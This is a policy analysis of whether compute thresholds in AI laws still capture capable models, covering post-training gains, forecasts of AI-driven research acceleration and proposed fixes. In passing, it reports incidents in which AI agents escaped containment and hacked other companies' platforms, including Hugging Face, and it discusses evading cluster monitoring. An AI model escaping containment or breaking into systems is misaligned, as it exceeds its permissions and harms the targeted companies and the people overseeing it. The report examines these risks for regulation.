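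Access could become much wider as the cost of an equivalent run falls. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. With a = 3, the equivalent run three years later costs $2.6 million at the same prices, or about $1 million if the compute that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years. With a = 10 and the same doubling, it costs about $26,000. These amounts exclude staff and failed experiments, which a newcomer might find harder to pay for than the final run.

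Self-training contributes to both effects, because leaders and followers can both use it. It may help the leaders more, since better base models gained more from reinforcement learning in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Distillation mostly widens access, since the leaders have no stronger model to learn from.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders overestimate the compute behind the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan said the same in a post on the same day as McCandlish's and added that many of the models used considerably less.

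The American laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the disclosure would mean less if it covered only pretraining. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training. Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside the states' definition of a frontier model.

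The word "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from public information, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5, from the tier below, as well. If Nesov is right, the threshold still catches Anthropic's best models. It also still catches Anthropic itself, because one model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

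Nesov's figures show how uncertain outside estimates are. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, using the standard approximation with about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. A regulator who relied on the earlier guess would have placed these models on the wrong side of the threshold.

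Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic in March 2025 as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, the company was still training most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure is the clearest evidence so far that a fixed threshold misses capable models. Two models from other developers had already passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. Any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been better than both, yet the threshold missed it if it used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also far exceed the capability that the threshold represented in 2023. With a = 3, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 has about 13 times the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP run from 2023.

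McCandlish's statement is less useful for choosing between values of a, because it is compatible with both slow and fast progress. Anthropic gave an upper limit but no totals for individual models, and nobody had trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 2023 for comparison.

Nor does the disclosure establish that self-training was the cause. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan did too, arguing that algorithmic progress has come to dominate capability gains. Neither separated post-training from pretraining. Anthropic's losses suggest that both contributed:

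| Claude model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The index rose 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while the loss hardly changed, so most of that gain probably came from post-training or longer reasoning. The index rose another 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the loss fell more than five times as far. Better pretraining must therefore have contributed to this second gain, whether through new methods, more compute or better text, and models may have written part of that text.

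Kaplan also expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own pace. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company with many chips would keep its lead by using them to find better methods, and the size of its final training run would be a poor measure of that lead. The threshold would then fail even to track the frontier, although the performance effect seemed to keep it useful for that purpose.

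These figures come from one company and may not apply to others. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has also argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and the disclosure supports that position. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures hurts Anthropic competitively, and a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

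McCandlish also cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said California's AI safety law didn't cover the hack because it relies on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports only that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. That could refer to the incident's severity rather than to compute, so this case is weaker evidence than the Claude models are.

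### When training fits on unmonitored hardware

A legislature can respond to falling compute requirements by lowering the threshold, but only as long as somebody can find the computers involved. Barnett examines this limit for an international agreement much stricter than present laws. Governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify that other countries do the same.

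Such an agreement works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the threshold is harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines the second condition first. Once a dangerous model takes less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. If progress continues, a dangerous model eventually fits on clusters too small to monitor, and governments can't enforce a threshold low enough to cover it. In Barnett's extreme case, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and he thinks governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

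An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a 10^26 FLOP run takes roughly 7,900 of them for a year. Under the forecast, after three years of progress at a = 3, matching that run would take about 290 chips. At a = 10, it would take 8, which would fit in a single server.

Suppose that a consumer card sustains 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. One card could then match the original 10^26 FLOP run with a year of computing after about 9.4 years at a = 3, or 4.5 years at a = 10. A one-off tenfold gain from post-training would bring the a = 3 date forward by 2.1 years. These dates are probably too early, because many methods help small runs less than large ones and a single card has little memory. They also assume that 10^26 FLOP was enough to train a dangerous model at the start. If it took ten times as much, every date would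 be later, by 2.1 years at a = 3 and by one year at a = 10.

backslashN read Anthropic's disclosure as a sign that this point is close. One proposal for a monitored slowdown of AI development, called Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than its authors thought, a hidden project needs fewer chips, and another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long.

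Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, matching it still takes about 10^26 FLOP. That means running thousands of H100s for a year, which would be difficult to hide. Both inputs are guesses, but the disclosure is a more immediate problem for reporting laws than for a monitored ban, because a model can fall just below the states' threshold and still need a large data centre.

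Even without better algorithms, a developer could also avoid monitoring by spreading one training run over many small clusters that are each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or having internet providers look for the traffic that such a run produces. Control becomes harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

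Lowering a threshold doesn't slow the progress that made it too high. Barnett therefore also proposes limits on research that raises general AI capabilities or makes distributed training easier. He expects these limits to be hard to enforce, particularly if AI systems can do the research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since a government can't make researchers forget a published method. He also sees no clear way to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he argues for acting early.

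## Capability forecasts that use compute as their input

Forecasters rely on the same link between compute and capability as legislators do. Forecasters typically estimate how much compute a leading company will have in some future year, adjust for better algorithms, and convert the result into a test score or the length of task a model could finish. Post-training can make both forecasts and thresholds less reliable because it raises capability without much training compute.

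### From spending to a score

Suppose a company spends $70 million on a training run, which buys 10^26 FLOP at the 2024 rental prices used earlier. A year later it spends three times as much, and each dollar buys 1.4 times the compute, so the new run takes 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have also become three times as efficient, effective compute, which counts both the added FLOP and the efficiency gain, has grown 12.6-fold. On a test where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, the forecast is a gain of 11 points.

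Now suppose the company also finds a post-training method that improves the model as much as using five times the compute would, adding another 7 points. A forecast that takes its threefold rate from a study of pretraining will miss those points, and one based on finished models will include such gains only at their past average.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company in a loop:

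1. The forecaster projects the company's compute and staff, and divides the compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Researchers, AI coders and experiments together raise software efficiency.
3. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
4. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research judgment is, which changes the inputs to the second step.

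The main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The December 2025 version estimated the effective compute needed to reach it by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

That last conversion can affect the forecast more than any assumption about chips or spending. One of the model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own alternative model has 8 parameters.

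In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on "uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated uplift at 2 and guessed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

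This model has no separate term for post-training. It includes post-training in software efficiency and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, thinks modelling data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on.

The August version also converts effective compute into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models were gaining 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a figure from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, each tenfold increase is worth about 13 points. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's similar index would then count as a 16-fold gain in software efficiency, though the two models had the same pretraining loss. The forecasting model can account for such a gain afterwards,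 but its compute inputs would not have predicted the timing. The AI Futures Project itself called the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

### Task length and a compute slowdown

Time horizons have grown along with compute, and a simple mechanism could explain why. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from July 2026, describes it for a task of n steps, each of which the model gets wrong with probability ε. If one mistake ruins the task, the longest task that the model completes with probability q has

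n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

steps. At a success rate of 50%, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and 0.5% allows about 138. Error rates usually fall as a power of compute, so, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in task length. The derivation assumes independent steps, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better. Reinforcement learning can also lower ε without adding much compute.

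Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens to task lengths if compute grows more slowly. Their model treats the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. Eventually, the growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. Training and experiments take fixed shares of the research budget, so growth in compute raises both factors in A × C. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

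From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. The model implies that time horizons would have doubled every 14 months if that compute had grown only 1.8-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share training methods. On a logarithmic plot, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same line for both families. The researchers called the evidence limited because most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks and the lines levelled off somewhat at the top.

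OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the model projects that an AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

A new post-training method can cause the length of tasks a model can complete to grow faster than compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, reports that time horizons began doubling every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, while compute costs grew no faster than before. At that rate, task length grows about 116-fold in two years, compared with 11-fold at the old rate. The post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning and concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had thought.

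METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), suggested that post-training might use compute more efficiently than pretraining as tasks got longer, but also that the recent gains might be a one-time boost from easy improvements. METR thought faster growth was more likely.

AI progress accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared, which suggests a link. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same pattern in three of four measures, though its data can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer answers that came with it.

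The choice of tasks also changes the conversion. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's test suite if the result is easy to check. It had expected a factor of only about 4. Self-training also has the best data for easily checked work, so a forecast fitted to tasks that are easy to check may be far off for tasks that are not, and vice versa.

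### Tenfold effective compute

A forecast in effective compute still has to say what the extra compute is good for. Redwood Research considers AI that already matches top human researchers and guesses that each further tenfold increase buys three things at once:

- three times as many copies running in parallel
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as going from the 2,000th best engineer to the 100th best

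The gains from successive tenfold increases multiply. Redwood Research's median guess for the first year after AI takes over AI research is six such increases, which would give about 700 times as many copies at nearly four times the speed. The improvement in rank would far exceed the number of people in any profession, so the post also measures quality in standard deviations and estimates that each tenfold increase adds about 1.2.

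Part of the evidence for that figure comes from post-training. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On programming contests and the AIME, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, but this counted only reinforcement-learning compute. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases its total compute by only 9%. Treating the o1 and o3 results as gains per tenfold increase in total compute would therefore understate what post-training can achieve while it still uses little compute.

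Redwood Research calls the exercise speculative. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that the same number can represent quite different outcomes. A company could use the same gain to make cheaper copies of a model or a smarter model, and only the smarter model would raise the highest level of danger.

### Triggers in the companies' safety policies

AI companies once used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations "after every 4x jump in effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but lengthened the period to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for evaluations after every doubling of effective compute or major algorithmic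 breakthrough. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

These triggers covered improvements that the legal thresholds ignore. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a company that never enlarged its training runs would still reach a fourfold increase in about 15 months. A post-training method equivalent to five times the compute would exceed the fourfold trigger at once, if the company could measure the gain. Converting post-training gains into compute is unreliable, as the estimates for Minerva showed. The calendar rule avoided this problem by requiring tests whether or not anyone had measured an improvement.

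Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic bases its threshold for AI-driven research on the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets this threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. The threshold is a warning line for one particular risk, so it serves a different purpose from the old testing schedule.

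Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to its filing with the US securities regulator, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that judgment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already met the threshold in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

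### Does progress compound?

If AI does the research, better AI could produce better algorithms, which would improve AI further on the same chips. Whether this loop speeds up depends on what economists and forecasters call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, r is λ/β.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort, because twice as many copies fit on the same chips. Replacing E with A in the equation gives

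growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

When r is above 1, λ exceeds β, and the growth rate rises as A rises. If β is 1, r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about five weeks. If r is 0.8 instead, progress continues, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes 14 months.

Epoch AI researchers estimated an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both a rapid acceleration and a loop that quickly fades. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 1, since algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year by their estimate and research compute grew by a similar factor. But in their model, research effort consists of experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't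 add chips to run experiments on. They knew that this assumption rules out acceleration from software alone when they chose it.

A less extreme version gives labour and compute separate weights. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour with fixed compute then raises the effective research effort by a factor of only 1.46. For the loop to accelerate, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is well above the median estimate of 1.2 but within the range of estimates. The historical estimates of r may also overstate labour's contribution, because researchers' compute also grew over the period they cover.

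AI could partly overcome this limit by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project expects any runaway acceleration to come mainly from this skill, which it calls research taste, because faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. Runaway acceleration would require taste to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. The limit may also be less strict for post-training, since a company can test many changes without repeating pretraining.

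### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

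Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra reasons that if training compute keeps growing as before, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour's contribution has to grow by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figure and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour must increase about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase.

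Tadepalli objects that METR's calculation leaves out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so labour and research compute would tend to rise together. With the formula above, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. When Tadepalli includes the likely increase in research compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Data on how Anthropic divides its compute over time could resolve much of this disagreement, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish such figures.

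METR's result also surprised the AI Futures forecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts it into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, AI will become able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave this an even chance before 2029.

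Such a large revision after one report is a reason to be cautious about both the old and new dates. But even a temporary acceleration matters for a fixed threshold. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would make them 16 to 27 times as efficient each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25 FLOP after 8 to 10 months instead of 25 months. These figures apply to the company making the discoveries, and others would follow only as the methods spread.

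### Would limits on experiments slow progress?

If experiments are the bottleneck, governments could in principle slow algorithmic progress by restricting research compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how many operations the original experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

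Many of the innovations needed very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, required almost no FLOP but used machines with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

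Barnett then examined which innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. Limiting total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of them, as would limiting each developer to the capacity of eight H100s. Both limits are far stricter than any current law. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

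The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than it includes. They might also have managed with less, since nobody required them to limit their use. Closed laboratories, whose innovations the study doesn't cover, may need larger experiments.

Compute may become a tighter bottleneck over time. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys. If the trend continued, the median in 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level could have a real effect. Barnett left out post-training but suggested that post-training experiments may take less compute, at least while developers spend little on post-training. If so, a cap on experiments would do least to slow post-training improvements, which are also the ones a training-compute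 threshold is most likely to miss.

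## How the laws count post-training compute, and proposals to change the threshold

The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws all count post-training compute towards their thresholds, so a developer can't stay below one by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. The laws differ in how they treat model-generated training text and companies that build on someone else's model. Neither difference matters much for self-training that uses less than 1% of pretraining compute. Covering models improved this way would require a lower threshold or a different kind of rule.

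### What goes into the total

Under California's SB 53, a developer adds up the operations in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" it applies to an earlier model. The California Department of Technology must review this definition every year and has published it with its review criteria.

The EU's rule is broader. The preamble to the AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which aren't binding but show how the Commission interprets the Act, do the same. The compute used to generate examples for later training therefore counts, even though the model is only doing inference at that point.

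SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning presumably count as part of that training, but it's less clear whether text that another model wrote before pretraining belongs to the original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, half of them written by a model with 400 billion active parameters. Training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and writing the 10 trillion tokens takes another 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Together they come to 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model exceeds the EU's threshold only if the writing counts.

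The two laws also treat modified models differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that can't find out that figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

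Under California's law, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company passed the threshold itself. Read literally, the law then leaves the model with no frontier developer to carry out the duties.

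| Compute used for | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data before pretraining | Counts | Unclear |
| Another company's later modification | Makes that company a provider above a third of the original compute | Counts towards the model's total, but each company must meet the threshold itself |
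| Answering users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### A post-training run of 0.4%

In the earlier example, reinforcement learning on a million problems took about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. Counting this compute pushes a model over a threshold only if pretraining alone used more than 99.6% of the threshold. If the run improves the model as much as tripling its pretraining compute would, models pretrained with between 33% and 99.6% of the threshold perform like models above it but remain outside the law. If the law ignored post-training compute, that range would be 33% to 100%.

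The modification rule makes even less difference. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro took roughly 0.4% of pretraining compute, about an eightieth of the share that would make a company a provider under the Commission's one-third test. If a different company had done the same training on a copy of the model, the test would not have made it a provider.

A legislature could try to fix this by giving post-training operations more weight. For the total to reflect a gain of g from post-training that takes a share s of pretraining compute, each post-training operation would have to count w times:

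w = (g − 1) / s

With g = 3 and s = 0.4%, w is 500. But suppose another developer gets the same gain from post-training that uses 39% as much compute as pretraining, the share that worked best for the largest chess model in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The right weight for that developer is about 5, and a weight of 500 would make its legal total 196 times its pretraining compute. No single weight suits both developers. To set individual weights, a regulator would have to measure each developer's gain, and the threshold was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary.

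Counting post-training compute in full is still worthwhile, because some companies now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they once did for fine-tuning. The pretraining-only rule that Heim and Koessler recommended would let these companies move a growing part of their training compute out of the total.

### Who can change the thresholds

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The Commission can also change the benchmarks and indicators it uses alongside compute.

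For a capable model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission doesn't need to change the threshold at all. It can designate the model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
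- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end users

This power could cover a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Its estimated pretraining compute is below the threshold, but its benchmark results and its ability to work as an agent would both support designating it. However, somebody has to notice such a model first. A provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, and a model that a company uses only internally may have no public benchmark results.

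Changing California's compute threshold would require legislation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but the bill's sponsors removed that power to answer opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. Before these changes, the bill would have let the state respond to low-compute capability gains without passing a new law.

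The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year. It must consider whether the definition still covers frontier models. It must also take into account whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets these last three criteria better than a test of the finished model does. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this fits the purposes of the state law.

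The department reviewed only public comments submitted before June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models. If the Legislature changes the definition in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on January 1, 2028. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a third between the recommendations and the new law. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

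### California's November report

Without waiting for the yearly review, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18, 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

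The governor's office linked these proposals to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. In one of them, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The state had considered that incident below SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents that involve their frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, escapes, its developer doesn't have to report even a serious escape under this rule. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures every year from January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, and those figures could leave out incidents involving such models.

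The November report recommends wider incident reporting, and this may be the easiest gap to close. Legislators need a compute threshold for duties that apply before anything has gone wrong, because they have to choose which models to focus on. Incident reporting doesn't need one, since it's clear after an incident which model was involved. The state could require every developer to report escapes and break-ins, and a small company whose models never caused one would have almost nothing to do. Someone would still have to define a serious incident, or the state might receive thousands of reports about harmless software faults.

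Baseline standards for all companies would go further and could burden developers whose models pose little risk. The main safeguard would be to keep the basic standards light and reserve independent testing for more capable models, which again requires a way to identify them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

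### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. In October, Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Anthropic said the draft reflected the policy framework it had promoted since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department, examine laboratories and their models periodically, and report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. It would also override some state AI laws.

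AI safety advocates objected to the draft's conditions for blocking a model. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lower compute threshold wouldn't answer this objection, because it would bring more models under the law without making any of them easier to block.

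David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold itself. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10^27 that leading models use, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

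A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. That is less than ten times a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the hundredfold gap doesn't fit these models. Sacks may still be right about the largest models, for which companies rarely publish compute totals.

His prediction about the future is better supported. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $1 million by 2030, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 48 new notable models above that level in 2028, most of them trained with far less compute than the largest. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover many models unnecessarily, but the companies training them would be far fewer than "most of Silicon Valley".

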